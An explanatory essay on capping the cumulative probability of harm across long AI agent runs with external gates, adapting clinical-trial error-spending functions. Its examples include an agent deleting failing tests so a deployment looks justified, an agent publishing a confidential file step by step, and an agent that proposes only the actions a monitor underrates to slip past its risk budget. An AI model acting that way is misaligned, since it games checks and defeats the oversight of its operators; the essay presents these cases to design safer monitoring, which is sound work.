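# Spending a Cumulative Risk Budget Across Long AI Agent Runs

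## Why long agent runs need one risk budget

A cumulative risk budget caps the probability that an AI agent causes a defined harm at any point in a task. Every action the agent takes uses up some of the budget. Agents now take hundreds and sometimes thousands of actions on one task with nobody checking each of them, and a risk too small to worry about in a single action can grow to more than 50% over a thousand actions.

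The word "agent" has no settled definition. A workable one comes from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. The study defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code, calling outside services or messaging other agents.

### A coding agent and its gate

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in an online shop's checkout page. The agent's language model reads the request and proposes opening a file. Ordinary software opens the file and returns its contents to the model, which proposes an edit, then a test run, then another edit because two tests failed. After several rounds, the tests pass and the agent deploys the new version, which then processes real customers' orders.

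Each round is a *step*, which *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) defines as one call to the language model together with any tool calls it produces. An *action* is a single tool call, such as one edit, one test run or one deployment. Most steps contain only one action. The *run* is the whole sequence of steps on the task.

Suppose the harm in this example is the loss of customers' order records. Deployment can cause it, and so can a test run if the agent points the tests at the live database instead of a copy. You can tell little about the danger from the kind of tool alone. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 45% of coding agents' tool calls were shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system that can list a folder or erase it. Harm can also happen without anyone attacking the agent. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues,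 2026) describes an agent that has to reschedule a meeting, doesn't confirm the recipient, and sends private notes to the wrong person.

A *gate* is software outside the agent that allows, refuses or escalates an action before it takes effect. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a gate that takes in the user's instruction, the run so far and the proposed action, and returns a verdict of pass, hold or block. It averages 25 milliseconds per call, so checking a thousand actions adds about 25 seconds. People can't review actions that fast. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. It suggests that one reason for the drop is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

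### Why a fixed limit per action fails

The simplest rule for a gate is to allow any action whose estimated probability of harm is below a fixed limit. Existing gates work roughly this way. Lin and colleagues compare two risk scores with two thresholds. One of the scores includes evidence from earlier steps, but the thresholds stay the same however long the run lasts.

Suppose that each action has a 0.001 probability of causing harm, exactly the gate's limit, and that the actions are independent, meaning that harm from one doesn't change the probability of harm from another. The probability of completing n actions without harm is then 0.999^n. The probability of at least one harm is 9.5% over 100 actions and 63.2% over 1,000, even though the gate has enforced its limit on every action.

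Assuming independence simplifies the calculation, but real agents probably violate that assumption. An agent that has misread which database is live will endanger the records with every test it runs, while in most other runs no test is dangerous. The probability of harm over the run would be only 0.001 if the thousand failures always occurred together, but 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 if no two ever did. A limit of 0.001 per action is therefore compatible with a probability of harm anywhere from 0.1% to 100% over the run.

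The *union bound* gets around this. Under this rule, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on one another. A whole run's risk therefore stays at or below 1% if the risks of its actions add up to no more than 1%. The bound is somewhat conservative because the sum counts overlapping failures more than once, but the difference is tiny when the actions are independent and the budget is small. For example, a thousand independent actions with a risk of 0.001% each have a true total risk of 0.995%, against a bound of 1%.

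Dividing the 1% equally requires knowing the number of actions. With ten actions, each may carry a risk of 0.001. With a thousand, each may carry only 0.00001, a hundred times less. If a gate assumes ten actions and the run takes a thousand, it no longer guarantees that the total risk stays within 1%. Assuming a thousand when the run takes only ten makes the gate refuse a good deal of work that would have fit within the budget.

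Equal division also works poorly because actions are not equally dangerous. When Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls sent through its public interface, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Deploying fixes to live web applications was among the riskier groups of actions, with an average score of 3.6 on a scale of 1 to 10. These scores are a model's relative ratings, not probabilities of harm. Suppose the shop's agent makes 400 edits and test runs at a risk of 0.000005 each and then deploys at 0.005. The total is 0.007, which is within a 1% budget. Yet an equal share of that budget over 401 actions is about 0.000025, so the gate would block the deployment the job was meant to achieve. A flat limit of 0.001 per action would block it too, but would allow 400 edits at 0.001 each, for a total of 0.4.

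### How long runs are

Agents' runs vary widely in length, so dividing the risk budget by one fixed number of actions would not suit them all. Zhu and colleagues collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in their daily research work between September 2025 and June 2026. The median session had 25 tool calls, but a few very long sessions raised the mean to 101.4. The table applies the arithmetic above to the lengths they measured.

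| Session length in Zhu and colleagues | Tool calls | Chance of harm at 0.001 per independent action | Equal share of a 1% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25 | 2.5% | 0.0004 |
| 90th percentile | 176 | 16.1% | 0.000057 |
| 99th percentile | 1,438 | 76.3% | 0.000007 |

Setting a gate's per-action risk limit for the 99th percentile of session length would restrict a median-length session to less than 2% of its budget. If the limit were set for the median length instead, it would be 0.0004 per action, and a session of 1,438 independent actions at that limit would have a 44% chance of harm.

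Watching the start of a run doesn't show how long it will last, either. Of the sessions that reach 25 tool calls, about one in five continues past 176 and one in fifty past 1,438.

Other datasets give different averages. Baumann and colleagues have almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers, with 2 million tool calls, or roughly 110 per session. *TraceDance* (2026) reports means of 52.4 tool calls for Claude Code and 22.2 for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant agent. All of these data come from people who volunteered or were easy to recruit, and the averages differ fivefold, so they are a poor basis for a planning figure.

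Some of the spread depends on what counts as one run. A session may contain many user requests, and Zhu and colleagues found a median of only 2 tool calls per request, with 113 at the 99th percentile. A budget for each request would therefore cover much shorter runs than a budget for the session, but it would reset with every user message.

The rest comes from things nobody knows at the outset. A failed test leads to another edit and another test. Baumann and colleagues found that people interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, a turn being the work between a user's message and the agent's next stop. The number of actions also varies with the user's expertise. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that one prompt set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100, with about 5 in a typical novice's session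 and 12 in an expert's. The study left out non-interactive use, where no person is at the keyboard, though it is a substantial share of the activity.

The longest runs seem to be getting longer. According to Anthropic, the 99.9th-percentile turn in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. In later data from Baumann and colleagues, the 99.9th-percentile turn lasts almost an hour.

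People are also giving agents bigger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of individual Codex users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. OpenAI estimated that by May, 70.2% of individual users had requested a task that would take more than an hour. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the company's own systems as able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. These figures measure human time, and we can only guess how many actions they correspond to, because an agent might do a day's work in fifty tool calls or in five thousand.

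Safety tests have not kept pace with the length of agent runs. Wang and colleagues report that runs in *HINTBench* average 24.0 steps, compared with 9.0 in ATBench and 5.4 in R-Judge, two earlier collections. Twenty-four steps is about the length of an ordinary coding session, but far shorter than a long one. Coding benchmarks include longer runs, and in one of the longest in *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) the agent took over 1,000 steps.

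### The problem stated exactly

The risk budget, δ, is the largest probability of harm that the operator will tolerate over the run. H_i is the harm event for the run's i-th action, here the event that the action destroys order records. When the gate allows action i, it deducts a *charge*, a_i, which is an upper bound on the probability of H_i. It deducts nothing when it refuses an action. A *ledger* records the charges and the budget left.

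The problem is then to choose charges a_1, a_2, … as the run proceeds, without knowing how many there will be, so that the probability of any harm event is at most δ and the agent still gets useful work done.

The gate can choose which risks the run takes on, but writing a smaller number in the ledger doesn't make a deployment any safer. The gate can allow the deployment and deduct its full risk from the budget, refuse it, pass it to a person, or wait for a lower-risk version, such as a release to a copy of the shop that no customer sees. Arriving at a trustworthy a_i is a separate, hard problem.

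Each charge also has to be *conditional on history*, meaning that it must remain a valid bound given everything that came before the action took effect. That history consists of the instructions, the earlier actions and their results, the proposal itself, and whatever led the agent to make it. The average risk of a deployment isn't a valid charge, because the agent chooses when to deploy. It may deploy because the tests passed or because it deleted two tests that kept failing, and the command is the same either way. Lin and colleagues describe an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder, and later creates a public link to the folder. Each operation looks routine on its own, but after the first two, creating the link publishes a confidential document.

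The gate has to keep this history itself because the agent may not retain it. When an agent's working text nears the model's limit, the software replaces it with a summary. Zhu and colleagues found at least one such replacement in 9.7% of sessions, presumably mostly long ones.

With charges of this kind, a short argument shows that controlling their sum is enough:

P(any H_i) ≤ sum of P(H_i) ≤ average of (a_1 + a_2 + …) ≤ δ

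The first inequality is the union bound. The second holds because each a_i bounds the risk of its action in every history that could have led there, and therefore also bounds the average risk over those histories. The third holds because the gate keeps the ledger's total from exceeding δ. The argument doesn't depend on the number of actions, so the run may stop at any time and for any reason. If the charges are too low, however, the guarantee doesn't hold.

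A gate that refuses everything satisfies the inequality, so the problem also requires useful work. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) describes a system that includes both requirements. It tries to maximize task success while keeping the estimated risk at each step within the remaining budget. If a step would exceed the budget, the system returns to the state before it and tries a different action. If a step would use up the budget exactly, the system allows it and then ends the workflow. The budget limits the bad tail of an accumulated safety cost rather than the probability of a harm event, but it is tracked in much the same way.

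Statisticians face a similar problem in clinical trials, where every early look at the data is another chance to declare a useless drug effective. They fix the total probability of that mistake in advance and divide it among the looks using a rule called a spending function.

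## How clinical trials spend an error budget

A clinical trial compares patients who receive a new treatment with patients who receive a placebo or the usual care. Even if the treatment does nothing, one group will usually end up somewhat healthier than the other by chance. If the researchers mistake that difference for a real effect, the result is a *false positive*. Before the trial starts, they set the highest probability of a false positive they will accept, called the *significance level* (α), which is usually 5%.

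At the end of the trial, the researchers calculate a *p-value*, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the treatment had no effect. They declare an effect if the p-value is 5% or less. Statisticians often express the same rule with a *z-score*, the observed difference divided by the typical size of a chance difference. When a treatment has no effect, the z-score is above 1.96 or below -1.96 5% of the time.

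This works for a single test on the complete data. But patients join a trial over months or years, and their results arrive gradually. An *interim look* is a test of the data collected so far, after which the trial may stop. Researchers look early partly for ethical reasons, since every extra month may leave patients on the worse treatment. *Interim Analysis* (DeMets and Lan, 1994) traces the practice to the Greenberg Report of 1967, which held that a trial should run no longer than it takes to establish a benefit.

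### How repeated looks inflate the error

Each look is another opportunity for the p-value to fall below 5% by chance. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe set out to calculate how fast the risk of a false positive grows, and whether the increase becomes noticeable only after a very large number of tests. They assumed a treatment with no effect and started with the distribution of z-scores at the first look. They then removed the trials that had crossed the threshold, added the next batch of data to the rest, and repeated these steps at each look.

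Proschan, Lan and Wittes (2006), in *Statistical Monitoring of Clinical Trials*, used this method for up to 20 looks and a million simulated trials for more than 20. The table gives their results for equally spaced looks with a 5% threshold at each, next to the error from the same number of unrelated tests.

| Looks at 5% each | Probability of a false positive | If the looks shared no data |
|---|---|---|
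| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 9.8% |
| 5 | 14.2% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 19.3% | 40.1% |
| 20 | 24.8% | 64.2% |
| 100 | 37.3% | 99.4% |

So the error has grown noticeably after two looks and nearly tripled after five. It keeps rising slowly toward 100% as the number of looks grows.

The false positive rate climbs slowly because the looks share data. The fifth look includes all the patients from the fourth, so a chance imbalance at the fourth look will probably still be there at the fifth. False positives therefore cluster in the same trials. The correlation between the z-scores at two looks is the square root of the ratio of the smaller sample size to the larger. With five equal batches of patients, it is √(4/5), or 0.89, between the last two looks and √(1/5), or 0.45, between the first and the last.

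A trial loses this protection if each look has vastly more data than the one before, because the old data then hardly count and the looks behave almost like unrelated tests. Proschan and colleagues put the worst case for five looks at nearly 22.6%, the figure in the right-hand column.

### Three ways to divide 5% over five looks

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is to divide α equally and require a p-value of 1% or less at each of the five looks. By the union bound, the total probability of a false positive is then at most 5%. The true total is lower because the same trial can produce false positives at more than one look. Proschan and colleagues give 3.3% for five equally spaced looks, so about a third of the budget goes unused.

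*Group Sequential Methods in Design and Analysis of Clinical-Trials* (Pocock, 1977) proposed dividing patients into equal groups and testing all the accumulated data after each group. Every test uses the same threshold, which is as lenient as possible while keeping the total chance of a false positive at 5%. For five tests, the threshold is a p-value of about 1.6%, or a z-score of 2.413.

Pocock's threshold can exceed 1% because statisticians know the joint distribution of the five z-scores when the treatment has no effect. Each z-score then has an average of zero and approximately follows a bell curve, and the sample sizes determine the correlations, so nobody has to estimate anything about the drug. A computer can find the threshold at which the probability that at least one of the five z-scores passes it is exactly 5%. Each z-score has about a 1.6% chance of passing this threshold. Those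 chances add up to 7.9%, but only 5% of trials of a useless treatment ever pass the threshold, because many of those trials pass it more than once.

Klim McPherson, who co-wrote the 1969 paper, had already made a similar calculation for ten looks. He found that a threshold of 1.07% at each look would bring the total back to 5%, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. An equal Bonferroni split would allow only 0.5% per look.

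A constant threshold makes the final analysis harder to pass. A trial that finishes with a p-value of 3% fails under Pocock's rule, although it would have succeeded if nobody had looked at the data early. Proschan and colleagues calculate that a trial with five looks needs 23% more patients than a trial with none to keep the same 80% chance of detecting a real effect.

O'Brien and Fleming proposed thresholds in 1979 that start out extremely strict and end near 5%.

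| Look | Share of data | Bonferroni | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 1.6% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 40% | 1% | 1.6% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 60% | 1% | 1.6% | 0.84% |
| 4 | 80% | 1% | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 100% | 1% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| Total false-positive probability | | 3.3% | 5% | 5% |

O'Brien and Fleming's rule requires a z-score of 2.040/√t at each look, where t is the share of the data collected so far. The required score is 4.56 at the first look, after a fifth of the data, and 2.04 at the last. Multiplying the z-score by √t gives a running total of the evidence, and the rule sets the same threshold for that total at every look. At the first look the total is based on little data, so only an extraordinary result can reach the threshold.

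With these thresholds, a trial needs only about 3% more patients. Strict early thresholds also suit medical practice, because the first patients may not resemble later ones, there are few deaths or recoveries to compare, and the doctors may still be learning the procedure.

You can get much of this benefit without knowing the joint distribution. Proschan and colleagues describe an adjusted version of Haybittle's 1971 method. It sets a threshold of 0.1% at each of the first four looks and 4.6% at the last. These add up to 5%, so the union bound keeps the overall false positive rate at or below 5% for any test statistic.

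### The spending function

Pocock's and O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds require a fixed number of equally spaced looks, which proved awkward in the Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial. The trial gave 3,837 heart attack survivors either the drug propranolol or a placebo, and its monitoring board planned seven looks with O'Brien and Fleming's thresholds. DeMets and Lan recount that the z-score for deaths reached 2.82 at the sixth look, against a threshold of 2.23, and that the board stopped the trial almost a year early.

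Afterwards, statisticians pointed out that the board had met according to the calendar, so the number of deaths between meetings varied. They also wondered what would have happened if the board had wanted another meeting a month later to settle open questions, since thresholds set for seven looks at the data don't cover an eighth.

Lan and DeMets (1983), in *Discrete Sequential Boundaries for Clinical Trials*, solved this by fixing how fast a trial uses up its error instead of fixing the schedule of looks at the data. Their *spending function*, α*(t), gives the total false-positive probability the trial may have used by time t. It starts at 0, never decreases, and reaches α at t = 1.

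Time here means the *information fraction*, the share of the planned information that the trial has collected. In a trial that compares averages, this is the number of patients observed divided by the number planned. In a trial that compares survival, it is roughly the number of deaths so far divided by the number expected by the end.

Lan and DeMets gave two formulas that are now standard:

- O'Brien-Fleming type: α*(t) = 2 − 2Φ(z/√t)
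- Pocock type: α*(t) = α × ln(1 + (e − 1)t)

In the O'Brien-Fleming type, Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal (bell-curve) variable falls below x, and z is the value it exceeds with probability α/2. For an α of 5%, z is 1.96.

This formula comes from imagining that someone watches the running total continuously and stops the trial when it reaches a fixed bar. If the treatment is useless, the total moves up and down at random. After reaching the bar, the total is equally likely to be above or below the bar at any later time t. The formula therefore calculates the probability that the total has reached the bar by time t as twice the probability that it is above the bar at time t.

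The Pocock type has no such derivation. If someone watched a trial continuously from the start, a useless treatment's z-score would be certain to cross any constant threshold, however high. Lan and DeMets instead chose a simple logarithmic curve because its thresholds come close to Pocock's.

The next table applies both formulas to a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit, with an α of 5%. To test for both benefit and harm, Lan and DeMets halve α and apply the resulting threshold on each side. The p-value thresholds follow from their published z-scores.

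| Share of planned data | O'Brien-Fleming type: total error spent | p-value needed at this look | Pocock type: total error spent | p-value needed at this look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% | 0.001% | 1.48% | 1.5% |
| 40% | 0.19% | 0.19% | 2.62% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 1.14% | 1.1% | 3.54% | 1.7% |
| 80% | 2.84% | 2.5% | 4.32% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 5% | 4.1% | 5% | 1.9% |

With the Pocock type, the trial may spend 1.48% at the first look, so the p-value threshold there is 1.48%. By the second look, the total may rise to 2.62%, which leaves 1.14% of new error to spend. The statistician sets the second threshold so that 1.14% of trials of a useless treatment would cross it without having crossed the first. That threshold is a p-value of about 1.6%. It is higher than 1.14% because roughly 0.5% of such trials would cross at both looks, and these were already counted at the first.

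The same rule applies at every later look k:

P(first crossing happens at look k) = α*(t_k) − α*(t_{k−1})

To solve it, the statistician needs the times and thresholds of the earlier looks and the time of the present one. The solution doesn't depend on future looks, so the board can decide on them later.

Suppose the board calls an extra meeting when half the data are in. The Pocock-type function allows a total of 3.10% by then, so the board can spend 0.48% on the extra look. That leaves 0.44% for the look at 60%, instead of 0.93%. The total by 60% is still 3.54%, because extra looks divide the same error into smaller parts.

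A look that comes right after another is still useful. Proschan and colleagues give an example with the O'Brien-Fleming type in which the third look, at 60% of the data, requires a z-score of 2.68. If the board looks again at 60.01%, there is almost no new error to spend, yet the required z-score rises only to 2.71. The rise is small because a trial that was below 2.68 at 60% can hardly be far above it at 60.01%, so very few trials of a useless treatment will cross for the first time at the later look. With the union bound alone, the later look would need a far more extreme result.

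### The planned maximum

The number and timing of looks can stay open, but researchers have to plan the trial's maximum size, because it is the denominator of the information fraction. Without it, 200 patients could be 10% of the trial or 90% of it, and nobody could read the permitted error off the curve. DeMets and Lan don't consider this much of a burden, since researchers have to work out how many patients or deaths they need before a trial begins anyway. An equal split needs a maximum too, as Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff note in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (2024). Some tests stay valid at every moment without a planned maximum, but they are constructed differently.

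The estimate of the maximum can also be wrong. In an example from Proschan and colleagues, researchers plan a six-year trial and expect 100 deaths. After two years there have been 60, and the forecast total rises to 150. If they kept 100 as the denominator, the trial would use up its whole budget at the hundredth death, with 50 of the forecast deaths still to come.

The researchers in the example avoid this by spending according to the calendar, which requires a fixed end date instead of a fixed number of deaths. After two of the six years, the O'Brien-Fleming-type function has spent only 0.01 percentage points of the one-sided α of 2.5%. The researchers can still calculate the thresholds, because the correlation between two looks depends on the ratio of deaths at those looks and not on the final total. With 25 deaths at the first look and 60 at the second, the correlation is √(25/60) whether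 the trial ends with 100 deaths or 150.

### Ending early and overrunning

If a trial crosses its threshold at the third look and stops, the error reserved for the later looks goes unused. The 5% limit covers every course the trial could have taken, including running to the end, so it still holds.

Trials tend to stop early when the data happen to be extreme, so the estimated benefit will be too large on average unless the researchers correct for it. *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) recommends planning such corrections in advance. It is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. The ICH endorsed the draft in June 2025, and the FDA, the US drug regulator, published it that September marked "not for implementation". Regulators' existing guidance, including the FDA's own from 2019,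 remains valid until the ICH agrees on a final version.

A trial may also stop without crossing any threshold for benefit. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial ended after fewer than 10% of its expected events had occurred because the drugs were unexpectedly harming patients. Other trials stop for *futility*, meaning they are unlikely to show a benefit even if they continue. Stopping for either reason can't add false positives, since it only removes later chances to declare success.

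If researchers set more lenient thresholds for success on the assumption that unpromising trials will stop early for futility, a trial that continues anyway may have more than a 5% chance of a false positive. The ICH draft therefore generally recommends *nonbinding* futility rules, which a board can ignore without raising that chance.

Data often continue to arrive after the decision to stop a trial, because patients remain in it while the data for the interim look are checked and cleaned. Statisticians call this *overrunning*. In its draft, the FDA tells companies to report both the interim analysis and an analysis of all the data, and to investigate any change in the estimated effect large enough to affect the balance of benefits and risks. DeMets and Lan argue that, in theory, a trial has succeeded once it crosses the threshold, whatever the later data show. They admit that doctors, and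 even statisticians, may feel uncomfortable with that argument.

A board sometimes continues a trial that has crossed its threshold, perhaps because a second outcome looks worrying. DeMets and Lan describe how to recover the α spent on past looks. The statistician treats those looks as if success had been impossible at them, which makes their α available to future looks. The board can recover it only because it gave up the right to declare success earlier. In alpha-investing, by contrast, declaring a discovery earns new budget.

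A trial can also run past its planned maximum, when it has no error budget left. In SAS's *Error Spending Methods*, the manual for a widely used statistics package, every spending function stays at its full value once the information fraction reaches 1. Suppose a trial uses its whole 5% and narrowly misses significance at the final look, so the company recruits another 200 patients and tests again. Any real chance of declaring success at that extra test pushes the total risk of a false positive above 5%.

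Researchers can plan for a larger sample and use a test that accounts for the increase. According to the ICH draft, if they enlarge the trial in response to the estimated effect and then use the ordinary test, the probability of a false positive can more than double.

### Looking when the results are promising

The board may choose when to look, but the calculation assumes that the choice doesn't depend on the results. Boards violate this assumption in practice. A board may meet again soon if the z-score is just short of the threshold, and wait longer if the trial shows little sign of an effect.

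Any schedule chosen without regard to the results limits false positives to 5% across all trials of a useless treatment. A board that has seen a trial's results can pick the schedule that gives that trial the best chance of crossing the significance boundary. If it does so every time, useless treatments will cross more often than they would under any one schedule, and the 5% guarantee no longer applies.

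Changing the look schedule in response to the results seems to do little damage with the usual spending functions. In 1989, Lan and DeMets studied trials with four planned looks in which the board doubled the number of remaining looks whenever the z-score came within 20% of the threshold. The false-positive probability hardly changed. In 1992, Proschan, Follmann and Waclawiw deliberately searched for the look times most likely to produce a false positive, given the results so far. DeMets and Lan report that deliberate abuse can double the error with some spending functions. With the common ones, Proschan and colleagues put the increase at no more than about a tenth, which would turn 5% into 5.5%.

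These figures apply only to the timing of looks. Lan and DeMets say that researchers must choose the spending function itself before they start monitoring the data. Otherwise, a board that sees a promising result at 20% of the data could switch from the O'Brien-Fleming type to the Pocock type and raise the error available at that look from 0.001% to 1.48%.

Regulators are stricter than the mathematics requires. The ICH draft asks companies to specify and justify the number and timing of interim looks before the trial begins. It accepts methods that allow some deviation, for instance when a committee meets on a set date and the number of patients differs slightly from the target. It also recommends that an independent committee review the interim results and keep them from the company, the doctors and the patients. People who know how a trial is going may change whom they enroll or how they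 judge the outcomes, and adjusting the thresholds cannot correct for that.

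## What carries over from trials to agents, and what does not

A trial's spending function limits the probability of one mistake, declaring a useless treatment effective. People who run agents speak of budgets for three different probabilities, and the trial method applies directly to only two of them.

### Harm, false alarms and wrong estimates

A *harm budget*, such as the online shop's 1% limit on losing order records, caps the probability that the agent's own actions cause the harm event. Roboticists had the idea long before language models could act. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits Ono and Williams with developing *risk allocation* in 2008. Their planner uses the union bound to divide the tolerated probability of breaking any constraint among the constraints, and looks for the division that minimizes the planner's objective function.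 Control engineers still work this way, for example in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026).

A *false-alarm budget* limits the probability that a monitor flags a run when nothing is wrong. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to score each of an agent's actions, then applies a statistical test to the scores so far to decide whether the run is heading for a wrong answer. It caps the probability that the test ever flags a run that would have succeeded, however many steps the run takes. Without such a cap, checking after every step raises the probability of a false alarm, just as repeated looks at the data do in a trial. *Who Drifted* (2026) monitored an AI judge, a model that grades other models' answers, by repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level after every observation. The test raised a false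 alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another.

An *estimation budget* limits the probability that a statistical bound calculated along the way is wrong. Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, repeatedly ask a language model whether a message is safe, unsafe or in need of escalation, and stop once one answer is clearly the most frequent. After each round they calculate a margin of error for each answer. In round m, each margin can be wrong with probability at most δ/(6m²), where δ here is the estimation budget. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, the probability that any margin is wrong, across all three answers and any number of rounds, is at most 0.82δ. This guarantee covers only which answer the model would give most often. That answer may be wrong, so the guarantee does not limit missed cases of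 self-harm risk.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) uses two budgets. The first is a fixed pool of capital. Before an agent issues a refund or changes a database, a gate sets aside a reserve from this pool to cover the possible loss. The second budget, which Chen calls alpha-spending, limits the probability that a reserve is too small. That probability is at most α_s for step s, and the α_s values add up to at most α. Since α does not limit the probability of loss itself, losses could occur in every run without using any of the second budget, as long as the reserves covered them.

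False alarms and wrong estimates are errors in the trial sense. They occur when someone applies a rule to misleading data, and a stricter rule makes them rarer. Harm can occur without any such error, because a deployment may destroy the order records even when everyone correctly agreed that the chance of this was 0.5%.

### The charge-sum bound

For harm, the accounting carries over. Number the allowed actions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let h_i be the full history before action i takes effect. The gate sets the charge a_i using only h_i. The bound has two conditions:

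- P(H_i | h_i) ≤ a_i for every allowed action and every history
- a_1 + a_2 + … ≤ δ in every possible run

If a run ends after 40 actions, set all later charges to zero and treat all later harm events as impossible. The proof then works for any number n of actions, with E standing for the average over all the ways a run could go:

1. P(H_1 or … or H_n) ≤ P(H_1) + … + P(H_n). This is the union bound.
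2. P(H_i) = E[P(H_i | h_i)]. The overall probability of harm from action i is the average of its probabilities under each possible history.
3. E[P(H_i | h_i)] ≤ E[a_i], by the first condition.
4. E[a_1] + … + E[a_n] = E[a_1 + … + a_n] ≤ δ. Averages add up even when the charges depend on each other, and the second condition caps their sum.
5. As n grows, the probability of harm within the first n actions can only rise, but it never exceeds δ. Its limit is the probability of any harm in the run, so that is at most δ too.

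No line uses independence or the length of the run. Suppose the shop's agent runs a test with a charge of 0.002. If the test passes, which happens 80% of the time, the agent deploys once at 0.005. Otherwise it deploys two smaller fixes at 0.004 each. The charges total 0.007 or 0.010, with an average of 0.0076, so the probability of harm is at most 0.76%. The gate needs no advance information about which way the run will go.

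In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang (2026) proves the same bound for agents that launch sub-agents. Line 4 would still hold if the total stayed within δ only on average across runs, but one run could then spend 5% as long as others spent very little. Wang's gate therefore enforces the limit in every run.

A careless risk estimate breaks the proof at line 3. In an example from Wang, half of the candidate actions are harmless and half have a harm probability of 2r. A monitor that reports r for all of them is right on average. But if the agent can recognize the dangerous half and proposes only those, each charge is half the action's real risk. With r at 0.002, five such actions would use up a 1% budget by the monitor's count, while their real risks would add up to 2%.

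Real charges are estimates, so a harm budget usually needs an estimation budget beside it. Let η be the largest probability that at least one charge in the run is too low. Harm can occur because a charge was too low, with probability at most η, or despite valid charges, with probability at most δ. The total probability of harm is therefore at most δ + η. An operator who wants 1% overall could allow 0.8% for charges and 0.2% for faulty estimates. Chen's companion paper, *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), proves a similar result for a budget measured in expected loss and other risk measures. It shows that the true risks of all allowed actions stay within the starting budget unless an estimate fails.

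### The product form

A slightly more generous rule multiplies probabilities of safety instead of adding risks. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, gives it for a fixed chain of decisions. Suppose a_i bounds the risk of action i given that no earlier action has caused harm. The probability of getting through the whole chain is the probability of getting through the first action, times the probability of getting through the second after the first, and so on. Therefore:

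P(no harm) ≥ (1 − a_1)(1 − a_2)(1 − a_3)…

The rule also works for charges set during the run, provided each charge a_i is an upper bound on the chance that its action causes harm, given the full history and no earlier harm. The gate keeps a running product of the terms (1 − a_i) and refuses any action that would take it below 1 − δ. The proof uses a ratio whose numerator is 1 while there has been no harm and 0 afterwards, and whose denominator is the running product. The average of this ratio starts at 1 and can't fall, because each action lowers the product by at least as large a proportion as it lowers the chance of having avoided harm. Since the product never falls below 1 − δ, the probability of no harm is also at least 1 − δ.

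The table shows the largest total the charges can reach under each rule when there are many small ones.

| Tolerated probability of harm | Adding charges | Multiplying | Extra budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1.005% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 5% | 5.13% | 2.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 10.54% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 69.3% | 38.6% |

At δ = 1% and a charge of 0.00001 per action, the product form allows 1,005 actions instead of 1,000, a gain hardly worth the trouble. Li also points out that ordinary calibration of each step separately doesn't establish the condition about earlier harm.

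### A gate has no threshold to move

O'Brien and Fleming cut the probability of a false positive at the first of five looks to 0.0005% by requiring a z-score of 4.56, without changing the drug or the patients. A gate can't reduce a deployment's risk this way. If the deployment has a 0.5% chance of destroying the order records and the ledger has 0.4% left, the gate has to refuse, and the 0.4% may go unused.

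A robot's planner can lower risk gradually, for example by flying a drone on a wider path around an obstacle. The closest equivalent for a software agent is to choose a different action. Wang's gate can send a request back to be narrowed, for example to one table instead of the whole database, and *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* samples another proposal when one doesn't fit the risk budget. This helps only if some safer action can still complete the task.

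Sampling alternatives also brings back the problem of repeated looks. Suppose the risk estimate is too low for 5% of proposals and the errors are independent. If the gate evaluates 20 proposals, there is a 64% chance that at least one estimate is too low, and a proposal with an underestimated risk is more likely than the others to pass. The estimation budget therefore has to cover every proposal the gate evaluates, including those it refuses, as Chen states.

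### The operator doesn't know the distribution

Trial statisticians can calculate thresholds because they know how z-scores are distributed when a treatment has no effect. Some trial statistics don't follow the usual bell-curve pattern, such as MaxCombo, which combines several comparisons of survival (*Group Sequential Design for Non-Proportional Hazards*, 2023). It was also unclear whether Lan and DeMets's method was justified for the win ratio, which compares patients in pairs, so *Group Sequential Methods for the Win Ratio* (2026) set out to show that the condition it requires holds for large samples.

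In a trial, the hypothesis that the treatment has no effect is precise enough to calculate with. An operator has no comparable hypothesis about how often a coding agent will erase a database table, so the charges against the risk budget have to come from estimates. Even a false-alarm test needs data on how scores behave in successful runs.

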